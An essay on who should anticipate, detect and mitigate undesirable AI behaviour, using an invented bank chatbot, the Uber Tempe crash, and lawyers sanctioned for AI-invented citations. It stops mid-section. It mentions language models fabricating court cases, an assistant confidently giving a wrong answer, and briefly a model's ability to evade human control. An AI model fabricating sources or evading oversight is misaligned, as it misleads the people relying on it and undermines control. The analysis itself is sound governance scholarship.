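# Responsibility for AI systems as a question of system design: who should anticipate, detect and mitigate undesirable behaviour

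## Who builds and runs an AI system, and what each can be asked to do

Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers all study responsibility for AI systems, which concerns who should keep a system from behaving badly and who should answer for it when it does. Here, *undesirable behaviour* means anything an AI system does that its makers, its users or the people it affects have good reason not to want, whether the source is an error, someone's misuse or a tendency of the model itself. Examples include a wrong answer about a bank charge and an action that nobody authorised.

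Responsibility is hard to assign partly because an AI system today seldom has a single maker. A company trains a large model and sells access to it, and other companies build products on that model to sell to their own customers. The *development chain* is the sequence of organisations and people from those who train a model to those who use it. This chain used to be shorter. A lender that wanted software to score loan applications would often work with the developer on that one task, so both could foresee most of what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with general-purpose models, whose chains include data suppliers, computing suppliers, model developers, hosting services, firms that adapt models and firms that build applications.

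### One product, followed down the chain

In an invented example, a bank wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about accounts, cards and mortgages. The *model developer* is the organisation that trained the underlying model, using a vast body of text and with no particular bank in mind. The *system provider* is a software firm that builds the model into a product and offers it under its own name. The firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here a few thousand sample conversations about banking. It also writes standing instructions and adds *safeguards*, which are protections around the model such as filters, permission limits or a required human approval. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own service. Its staff load the bank's documents and decide which topics go to a human colleague. The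 software firm pays an *outside evaluator*, a testing company that built no part of the system, to check the product for two problems, leaks of account details and abusive language.

A customer, the *user*, asks whether there is a charge for repaying her fixed-rate mortgage early. The assistant answers that the bank waives the charge in the final year, which was true until January. She repays the mortgage, and the bank takes £3,800 from the account she shares with her husband, who did not use the assistant.

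The wrong answer had several causes. The bank had loaded the new list of charges without removing an old leaflet. The model tends to give a definite reply when its documents conflict, and the firm's fine-tuning strengthened this tendency because few of the sample conversations included an admission of doubt. A manager at the bank had also switched off the rule that sent mortgage questions to staff, because the queue had grown too long. Suppose that if any one of these causes had been absent, the customer would have got the right answer or reached a member of staff.

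| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its training data and test results, and such records of use as its contracts allow | The model, and the terms on which others may use it |
| Software firm | Its own examples and instructions, and the model's output | Fine-tuning, instructions, filters, the choice of model |
| Bank | Its documents, the conversations, the complaints | Documents, permitted topics, handover to staff, whether the assistant runs at all |
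| Customer | Her own conversation | Her question, and how far she relies on the reply |
| Husband | The money leaving the account | Nothing beforehand; he can complain afterwards |
| Testing company | The product as supplied for the test | Nothing directly; it can report what it finds |

Only the bank could see the leaflet. The model developer knew most about the model's tendency to answer despite a conflict, but nothing about this bank's mortgages. Wang and colleagues describe a general pattern in which a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer need not know what the fine-tuning is for. They do not conclude that this relieves developers of responsibility. Developers keep access to the core components, control what they release, and are so few that everyone further down depends on their choices.

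### Anticipating, detecting and mitigating

Three duties recur in discussions of what the parties owe. To *anticipate* is to work out how a system may go wrong before harm occurs, mainly through *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults before others do. To *detect* is to notice undesirable behaviour once it happens, which organisations do by *monitoring*, or watching for signs of it while the system is in operation. To *mitigate* is to take any step that makes the behaviour rarer or less harmful, from retraining a model to shutting a system down.

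Red-teamers at the model developer could have discovered that when two documents conflict, the model picks one, but they could not have discovered the leaflet. Someone at the bank might have found the wrong answer in an afternoon by asking the assistant about each item in the current list of charges. Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that testing a model on its own cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because instructions, fine-tuning and users' habits change how the same model behaves.

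The bank seems responsible for detection because it holds the conversations, but the reply was fluent and polite, so only a reader who knew the current charges would have noticed the error. Several parties could mitigate the problem, at very different speeds. The bank can delete a leaflet in minutes. The software firm can instruct the assistant to give the date of any document it relies on, which helps every bank that buys the product. The model developer would need far longer to retrain the model, and the change would affect every product built on it, including some whose users wanted definite answers.

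Someone who knows about a problem may lack the authority to act on it. If an analyst at the software firm spots the error first, she cannot switch off the bank's assistant unless the contract gives her firm that *decision right*, the recognised authority to make a given decision.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People may disagree about who is responsible for the £3,800 simply because they mean different things by "responsible". In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four senses of "responsible". They also ask speakers to be exact about the occurrence, which may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence.

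An actor is *causally* responsible for an outcome if it was a cause of that outcome, even if it was not the only or main one. The test they suggest is whether the actor's contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. By that test, the model developer, the software firm, the bank and the assistant all caused the wrong answer. The assistant is included because a cause does not have to be a person.

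*Role* responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. For example, a clerk at the bank might have the job of catching wrong answers by reading 50 of the previous day's 4,000 conversations. She has this task even though she did nothing to produce the error. The model developer contributed to the error, but nobody gave it the task of keeping the bank's charges up to date. Porter and colleagues add that whoever assigns a role should state it clearly, fit it to the context, make sure the person can carry it out with the support available, and avoid conflicts with the person's other duties. The clerk's role doesn't meet the third of these criteria, because she had only about one chance in eighty of seeing the conversation that contained the error.

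Their scheme divides moral responsibility into two layers. An outcome is *attributable* to someone who helped to cause it, could realistically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. That person is *accountable*, or open to blame, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others may expect. The manager who switched off the handover to staff probably meets all of these conditions if he knew that the assistant was unreliable on mortgages. The engineer who chose the sample conversations acted freely and helped to cause the error, but may have had no way to foresee it. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues prefer a milder notion for people in her position, which they call *answerability*. Others may fairly ask her to justify what she did, and whether she deserves blame depends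 on the reasons she gives. They adopt this notion partly because safety engineers want colleagues to report problems without fear.

*Liability in law* can arise from negligence, which in common-law countries requires a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind the duty covers. It can also arise from a contract, which mostly binds only the parties to it. The couple have a contract with the bank and none with the software firm, so the bank may have to compensate them even if the larger fault lies in the fine-tuning. The law can also make an employer pay for an employee's wrong, so the bank may have to pay even if the manager deserves the blame. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can cause things and have tasks but have no moral or legal duties, so the assistant can be neither blamed nor sued.

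These senses of responsibility are connected. According to Porter and colleagues, having caused an outcome is necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but is not sufficient for either. Investigators often forget that it is not sufficient. The paper cites NHS England guidance that advises people investigating patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers take it to imply blame.

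Blame and liability also tend to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Porter and colleagues call a person who absorbs the legal liability a *liability sink*. Their example is the crash in which Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone carried criminal liability, although investigators had documented serious engineering failures, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. In the bank example, the clerk is the person most likely to become a liability sink.

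### The problem of many hands

When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced this *problem of many hands* in 1980, writing about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, and returned to it in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022).

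Nissenbaum begins with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it. They are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She then observes that software spreads both the causes and the faults across four levels. Companies make it, and no single person in a company makes all the decisions. Separate groups write separate parts, often on top of code from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs. Hardware may also fail, so investigators cannot always tell whether the code or the machine was at fault. When harm follows, its most visible cause is often removed from the decision that mattered. Nobody steps forward, some because they honestly don't know who is to blame and others because they don't want to answer for it.

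The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, inflated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One operator had grown used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which were unrelated to patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

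General-purpose models complicate this further, because many people have already worked on the component a firm buys. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these contributions as a solvable technical problem. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about how much work this would take. Product law in the United States generally spares the supplier of a sound component that someone else built into a faulty product, provided the supplier took no substantial part in the integration. That rule depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. Fine-tuning blends the two, so a court would have to reconstruct what each party modified and how the change led to the harm. In the bank's case, it would have to establish how much of the false confidence came from the original model and how much from the sample conversations.

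Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Many did not think the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were theirs to address, or that they had the power or ability to do so.

Individuals may still be at fault. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects a common excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it cleared one person, it would clear all the others too, and no one would be responsible for anything an organisation does. But he concedes that after a great organisational failure, the sum of every individual's fault can still look small beside the damage.

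### The responsibility gap

In a many-hands case, several people had some control, and it is hard to work out each person's share. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes cases in which no one had enough control to be held responsible.

1. We may justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives.
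2. With an ordinary machine this settles the matter. If the machine works as its maker specified, the operator answers for the results; if it does not, the maker does. The operating manual passes control from one to the other.
3. A learning machine has no such fixed specification. Its designers cannot read what a neural network has learned and can only test it from outside. If it goes on learning in use, its surroundings shape it further, and errors are part of how it learns.
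4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because the machine works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. Neither maker nor operator, therefore, has enough control over some of what the machine does, and to blame them for it would be unjust.
6. Society will not give such machines up, so there will be harms for which nobody can justly answer.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this.

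The point about neural networks applies to the bank, since nobody could have found the wrong answer by inspecting the model in advance, but the point about learning in use does not if the developer stops the model from changing before release. The unpredictability of neural networks is weak grounds for concluding that nobody is responsible. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. Thompson's standard for executives supports a similar view, since they need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. A bank that loads two conflicting documents and removes the human check can expect some wrong answers, even if it cannot say which. The responsibility gap is real for the single sentence the customer read, but much narrower for the bank's decision to let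 the assistant answer mortgage questions unsupervised.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a responsibility gap would matter. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create such a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Ryan and colleagues want to narrow any gaps they find, mainly so that engineers can learn from accidents and nobody is left exposed to unfair blame.

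### Two open questions

Whoever handles the couple's complaint must first decide whether to respond to the failure by changing designs or by holding individuals to account. The bank could restore the handover to staff and put an expiry date on every document it loads. It could also discipline the manager. Thompson criticises organisations that rely on either policy alone. Penalties for individuals can fall on people who could not have prevented the outcome, and penalising only the organisation treats its members as all equally guilty or all excused.

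The remaining question is which party should do what. Someone has to look for the model's tendency to answer despite a conflict, someone has to check the conversations against the current charges, and someone needs the authority to switch the assistant off. The bank, the software firm and the model developer can each give reasons why one of the others should do it.

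## The view that responsibility is a matter of how the system is designed

A safety engineer looking into the couple's £3,800 would probably start with the old leaflet and the switched-off handover, and ask how the bank's arrangements let a wrong answer reach a customer. The engineer would ask later, if at all, whether the manager was careless. Engineers and psychologists developed this approach for aircraft, power stations and hospitals, and its supporters think it applies to AI with few changes.

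### Latent conditions

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason contrasts two ways of explaining a hospital accident. Those who take the *person approach* look for forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness in whoever was closest to the patient, and respond with retraining, extra procedures or discipline. Those who take the *system approach* expect people to make mistakes even in the best organisations, and ask why the defences against those mistakes failed.

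Reason argues that nearly every accident combines active failures with latent conditions. *Active failures* are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses in a system or organisation that do no harm until some event exposes them. They come from decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures, and those decisions need not have been bad. For example, understaffing makes errors more likely, and an alarm that nobody trusts leaves a lasting hole in the defences. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many you swat, and latent conditions to the swamp they breed in. The next active failure is hard to predict, but people can find and remove latent conditions before they contribute to an accident.

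The bank's leaflet was a latent condition from January, but the handover rule kept it harmless as long as staff answered the mortgage questions.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the analysis of the Therac-25 accidents, takes the system approach further by defining system safety as the management of hazards (quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, 2025). A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. Designers often cannot control those conditions, so they try to keep the system out of hazardous states.

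In Leveson's theory, safety is an *emergent* property. It belongs to the whole system, including its people and rules, so an engineer cannot establish it by examining the parts one at a time. In the bank's assistant, for example, no part broke. The search function returned documents about early repayment. The model gave a definite answer, as its training had encouraged. The filter checked for abuse and for leaked account details, and correctly found neither.

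A part can also be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX by telling regulators that it had performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody told pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. One is that the controller of a process, whether a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an adequate understanding of how the process behaves. The bank's clerk has the goal of catching wrong answers, but she sees one conversation in eighty. Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud,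 partly with the help of a risk-scoring system. Some families had to sell their homes. The designers' understanding of the process did not include the effect of a false accusation, so they had no reason to build in a safeguard against it.

### From aircraft to language models

Much research on AI safety concerns the model itself, including its training objective and test scores. Dobbe objects that this research leaves out how people use the model. Developers can adjust a crime-forecasting model until its outputs meet some measure of fairness. But no change to the model alone would stop officers from making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. If they do, the arrest records remain skewed, and developers may train the next model on those records.

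The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about large language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. A phishing email, one of their examples, might urge the reader to open a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous sites.

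The essay's title is stronger than its argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used and which developers should train models to refuse to produce. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections make sense inside the model and others around it, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose between them. That seems right for the bank, because the tendency to answer despite a conflict belongs to the model, and fixing it there would help every firm that builds on it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the study of such general tendencies, including a model's ability to evade human control, "upstream" safety. "Downstream" safety is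 the traditional engineer's assessment of a system in its setting. A defensible version of the design view needs both, since the model is one of the designed parts of the system.

Designers also need to know which arrangements of parts to try. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, searched the literature for *design patterns*, or reusable solutions to recurring problems, and Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) described them in *Responsible-AI-by-Design*. The agency's online catalogue, CSIRO's *System-level Product Design Patterns*, lists 14. Five of them would look like this at the bank:

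| Pattern | At the bank | Drawback that Lu and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials: a record of every component, version and supplier | The bank can look up which model its assistant runs on | More to manage |
| AI mode switcher: a way to turn the AI off or pass its decision to a person | Mortgage questions go to staff | Lower efficiency |
| Multi-model decision-maker: several models answer the same question | The assistant replies only if two different models agree | More development work and skill |
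| Continuous ethical validator: a running check of outcomes against requirements | A program compares every charge quoted with the current list | May not suit every kind of risk |
| Ethical black box: a log that nobody can alter | An investigator can see which document a reply relied on | Privacy |

The catalogue is good evidence of what designers can do, but poor evidence of how much it helps, because Lu and colleagues included papers that proposed a concrete solution whether or not anyone had measured its effect. The bank already had a simple mode switcher, but a manager switched it off, and letting one person remove a safeguard without anyone else's agreement is also a design decision.

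### What layered checks are worth

Because every check is imperfect, designers often use several. Suppose the bank puts three checks between the assistant and the customer, and each misses 1 wrong answer in 10. If the checks fail independently, all three miss 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 of the wrong answers, so 1 in 1,000 reaches a customer.

Now suppose that all three checks consult the same folder of documents, and that 5% of wrong answers come from an out-of-date document in that folder. All three checks miss these errors, so at least 5,000 of the 100,000 get through. If each check still misses 1 in 10 errors overall, it misses 1 in 19 of the remaining 95,000. If those misses are independent, about 14 of the remaining errors get past all three checks. The total is about 5,014, roughly fifty times as many as before.

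Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, because each one still catches nine errors in ten. Adding a fourth check that used the same folder would catch only 13 of the 5,014. If the fourth check instead used the bank's billing records and failed independently of the others, it would catch about 4,500, even if it also missed one error in ten.

Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with harm getting through when the holes in every slice line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that this picture assumes the holes open and close at random. But a shared blind spot puts a hole in the same place in every slice. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignore the risk because the product is tiny. The danger is acute when a firm uses one copy of a model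 to check another. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that copies of a model share its defects, which reliability engineers call *common-mode failure*. A second copy may help with random slips, but it protects little against a mistake the model makes consistently.

### The argument and the claims that travel with it

Put at its strongest, the case for the design view runs as follows.

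1. People and trained models will go on making mistakes, however carefully anyone selects, trains or warns them.
2. Whether a mistake does harm depends on the conditions in which it happens and the defences around it.
3. Designers and managers largely set those conditions and defences, and can look for weak points in advance.
4. The same conditions lead different people into the same mistake, so punishing or replacing one person leaves the danger in place.
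5. The duty to prevent harm should fall where it will prevent the most.
6. Therefore the duty to prevent undesirable behaviour is mainly a duty to design the whole system well and to keep checking the design in use.

The conclusion is about what people should do from now on. Supporters often confuse it with three other claims: that design explains most failures, that changing the design prevents more failures than blaming people does, and that blame is therefore misplaced.

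The claim that design explains most failures is hard to test. Reason cites a finding from aviation maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless, but a lapse can be blameless without being caused by design. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also cautions that what investigators find depends on what they look for. The "domino" model of the 1930s concentrates on the individual's faults and unsafe acts, so investigators who use it will tend to find careless individuals. Those who look for latent conditions will nearly always find some, because almost every act can be traced to an earlier management decision.

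Even if design explained most failures, it would not follow that changing the design prevents more of them than blame does. A condition may cause many failures and still be too expensive to change. Changing the design could also prevent more failures than blame does even if design explained very few of them. In the 1960s the American car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers, a view that Ralph Nader attacked in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Even if the industry had been right about the cause, seat belts would have saved many of those drivers.

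There is little direct evidence for the prevention claim. Reason cites nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which have fewer accidents than expected given their dangers and look for system-wide reforms when something goes wrong. But he gives no figures comparing design changes with discipline. Many of these organisations also employ large numbers of former military staff and run on a strict hierarchy in normal times, so their record cannot show which feature explains their safety. The claim is most plausible for slips, because the threat of punishment cannot deter people from doing what they never chose to do, and less certain for deliberate choices, such as switching off a check to shorten a queue.

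The claim that blame is misplaced doesn't follow from either the prevention claim or the explanatory claim. Someone may deserve blame even if blaming them prevents nothing, unless blame is justified only by the harm it prevents, which many people would deny. And if a decision to remove a safeguard explains the harm, whoever made that decision may deserve blame, so the explanatory claim may only move blame up the organisation. The prevention claim does support the narrower conclusion that an organisation that wants fewer failures should not rely mainly on blame.

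### Blameless review

The last lesson Dobbe takes from Leveson is, in her words, that "blame is the enemy of safety." This is largely because people who expect punishment keep quiet about errors and near misses, so their organisation cannot learn where its weak points are. Reason thinks the lack of any reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster.

A *blameless review* is an inquiry in which the people involved in an incident describe what they saw, knew and did, without facing discipline for an honest account. The reviewers ask why each action made sense at the time, then recommend changes to the system. At such a review, the bank's manager might say that his superiors judged him on waiting times and that nobody had told him how the assistant handled conflicting documents. The bank would then know about two more latent conditions. If he feared for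 his job, he might say only that he had acted within his authority.

Approaches described as "blameless" usually still treat some conduct as blameworthy. Reason accepts that some unsafe acts are outrageous, and wants organisations to have a *just culture*, a shared understanding of which conduct is blameless and which is blameworthy. Someone still has to judge individual cases, and Dobbe passes on advice from the safety researcher and pilot Sidney Dekker, who would keep that process separate from performance reviews, allow appeals, include people who know the work, and decide openly who chooses those people.

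Candid warnings can also fail to change a decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressures at NASA and its contractor outweighed their warnings. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation must agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, or staff will have to win the argument again each time. In the bank example, the person who raises the alarm needs a decision right, or quick access to someone who has one.

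### Moral crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Here, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation. The legal counterpart is a *liability sink*, a person who is held legally liable for such a failure.

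Elish's account of Air France flight 447, which Kroll and colleagues quote, shows how blame can fall on human operators without anyone looking for a scapegoat. She traces the crash mainly to interactions between the pilots and the automation. Certification did not cover such interactions, and the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way it recognised, so the pilots were the only remaining part that could have "failed". Kroll and colleagues expect the same when a hospital makes a nurse responsible for checking a chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends an unsuitable medicine, people will ask why the nurse missed it.

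Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, a rule designers could apply in advance. The bank could follow it by giving the clerk better tools and the power to suspend the assistant, or by expecting less of her. The model can also serve as the crumple zone. Singhal argues that when people say a model "went rogue", they blame the machine and overlook those who trained, configured and deployed it.

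### The death in Tempe

The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018 is also a standard example of a moral crumple zone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it disregarded her previous positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system to hold off hard braking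 for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if a crash had become unavoidable. That left the operator to respond to the emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her. It listed three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving unit:

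- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
- ineffective oversight of the operators;
- inadequate measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails.

It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

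The phrase "safety culture" referred to specific decisions. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference, and had not fully replaced them. Volvo's simulations suggest that the Volvo systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The unit had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

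Kroll and colleagues report that prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide before she pleaded guilty to endangerment. NTSB investigations are blameless reviews on a national scale, in the sense that the agency's rules exclude findings of fault or liability and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages over an accident. Its finding of "probable cause" therefore did not assign fault or liability to the operator or the company.

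Supporters of the design view can point to the changes Uber made before it resumed testing that December. It kept the Volvo's own braking active, put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. Unlike a conviction, these measures protect pedestrians no matter who is in the driver's seat. Supporters can also cite the NTSB's conclusions that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and that the operator's distraction was a typical result.

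Findings from the same investigation also support the view that the operator bears responsibility. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Neither fatigue nor drugs affected her. Uber prohibited phone use, and the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that she knew this. Complacency is a weaker explanation for starting a television show than for letting one's mind wander.

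Elish's concept therefore fits the outcome of the case better than the operator's conduct. The operator had real control in the seconds before the crash, and she neglected the task Uber most needed her to do. Yet she alone carried criminal liability for a crash that several company decisions had made more likely. Uber made its reforms after a death and during a federal investigation, and the pressure to answer for what had happened may have been part of the reason it acted, so the reforms do not prove that redesign works without blame.

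### Whether a system can have a duty

Critics of the design view object that a system cannot hold a duty, because nobody can question a safety culture or give it an instruction. They conclude that making the system responsible amounts to making nobody responsible.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that gaps in responsibility result from human choices and that the technology does not make them inevitable. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes a related position, that an algorithm's behaviour is best understood as the product of its designers' and users' decisions. On this view, nobody is answerable for the lift that strands an executive only because its maker sold it, and the building's owner installed it, without settling who would answer for such failures. Singhal, who also treats safety as a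 property of the whole system, holds that only people and institutions can be accountable, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. He wants incident reports to record who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

"The design failed" is then shorthand for a set of decisions, and anyone who says it should be able to list them. At Uber, people decided to disable the Volvo's braking, cut the crew and give the safety job to someone with no background in it. A good design assigns duties as well as arranging parts. At the bank, it would specify who removes old documents when the charges change, who may switch off the handover to staff, and who else has to agree.

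This answer preserves the conclusion that the main duty is to design well, but it weakens the claim that blame is misplaced. Once the list has names on it, people can reasonably ask whether each person decided badly. Some did not, since a sensible decision can create a latent condition. The manager at the bank had a long queue and perhaps no warning about the assistant, but only an inquiry into his decision could establish whether that excuses him.

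## The view that responsibility stays with individual people

An inquiry at the bank might find that the manager knew the assistant was unreliable on mortgages and switched off the handover anyway. Supporters of individual responsibility would say he should then answer for the £3,800, and a better way of handling documents would not change this.

### The case for personal duties

Unlike a filter or an approval step, a person can weigh reasons, refuse an instruction and later explain the choice to anyone it harmed. A company has legal duties, but it performs them only when an employee acts.

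People decide how a system is designed, so supporters see careful design as one of the things conscientious people do. They conclude that the design view relies on personal duty and cannot replace it.

Supporters also worry that if everyone shares a duty, no one will perform it. If six employees share the job of keeping the bank's documents current, each can assume that another has removed the leaflet. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested a similar idea in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Their participants sat in separate rooms and heard someone on an intercom apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear.

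The experiment supports a weaker claim than the slogan. If five people each act independently with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. But a seizure is obviously an emergency, and the participants could not see whether anyone else was reacting. An old leaflet attracts no attention, and people who share an office can see that none of their colleagues is worried about it. In those conditions, making one named person responsible is much safer than sharing the duty.

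The last argument for individual responsibility is deterrence. A manager who expects to be held personally responsible for removing a safeguard has a reason to find out what it was for. The threat should work mainly on deliberate choices, such as removing a safeguard or skipping a check.

### The duty to speak up

Engineers' professional codes contain duties of this kind. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If an engineer's judgement is overruled and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch warned their managers, but under this code they would also have had to consider whom else to tell.

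The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, has a similar rule in its 2018 code. Members should report signs that a system may cause harm, and if their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". The code also warns that careless reports can themselves cause harm.

Neither society has much power over the people who build AI systems. Each can discipline its own members, but an engineer can train language models for a whole career without joining either. Lawyers need a licence to practise, and courts can penalise them directly, so their recent problems with AI are a better test of what personal duties achieve.

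### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent such decisions, with judges' names and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first case of this kind to attract wide attention, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases it cited. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the invented decisions after the court questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" to ensure that their filings are accurate.

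The duty to check a court filing is unusually clear. Under US federal rules, whoever signs one certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. Looking up a cited case usually takes minutes and doesn't require understanding how a language model works.

Later courts have looked closely at how each lawyer behaved. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

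A judge punished a New York lawyer much more severely, imposing a sanction that ended the case and then ordering him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Ending a case is a blunt way to enforce a lawyer's personal duty, because the client loses too. In July 2026 an appeal court that suspected AI use sanctioned another lawyer and referred the matter for possible discipline, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

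In all these cases lawyers were sanctioned, although software had made up the false material. Specialised legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering also make such errors, at rates of 17% to 33% according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The makers of these tools help to cause the errors, but only the lawyer promises the court that the brief is sound.

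### Whether sanctions have reduced the number

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that publicity about the Avianca case would deter other lawyers from submitting AI-invented material. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive. He was commenting on a database of the same name, in which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects court decisions about such material.

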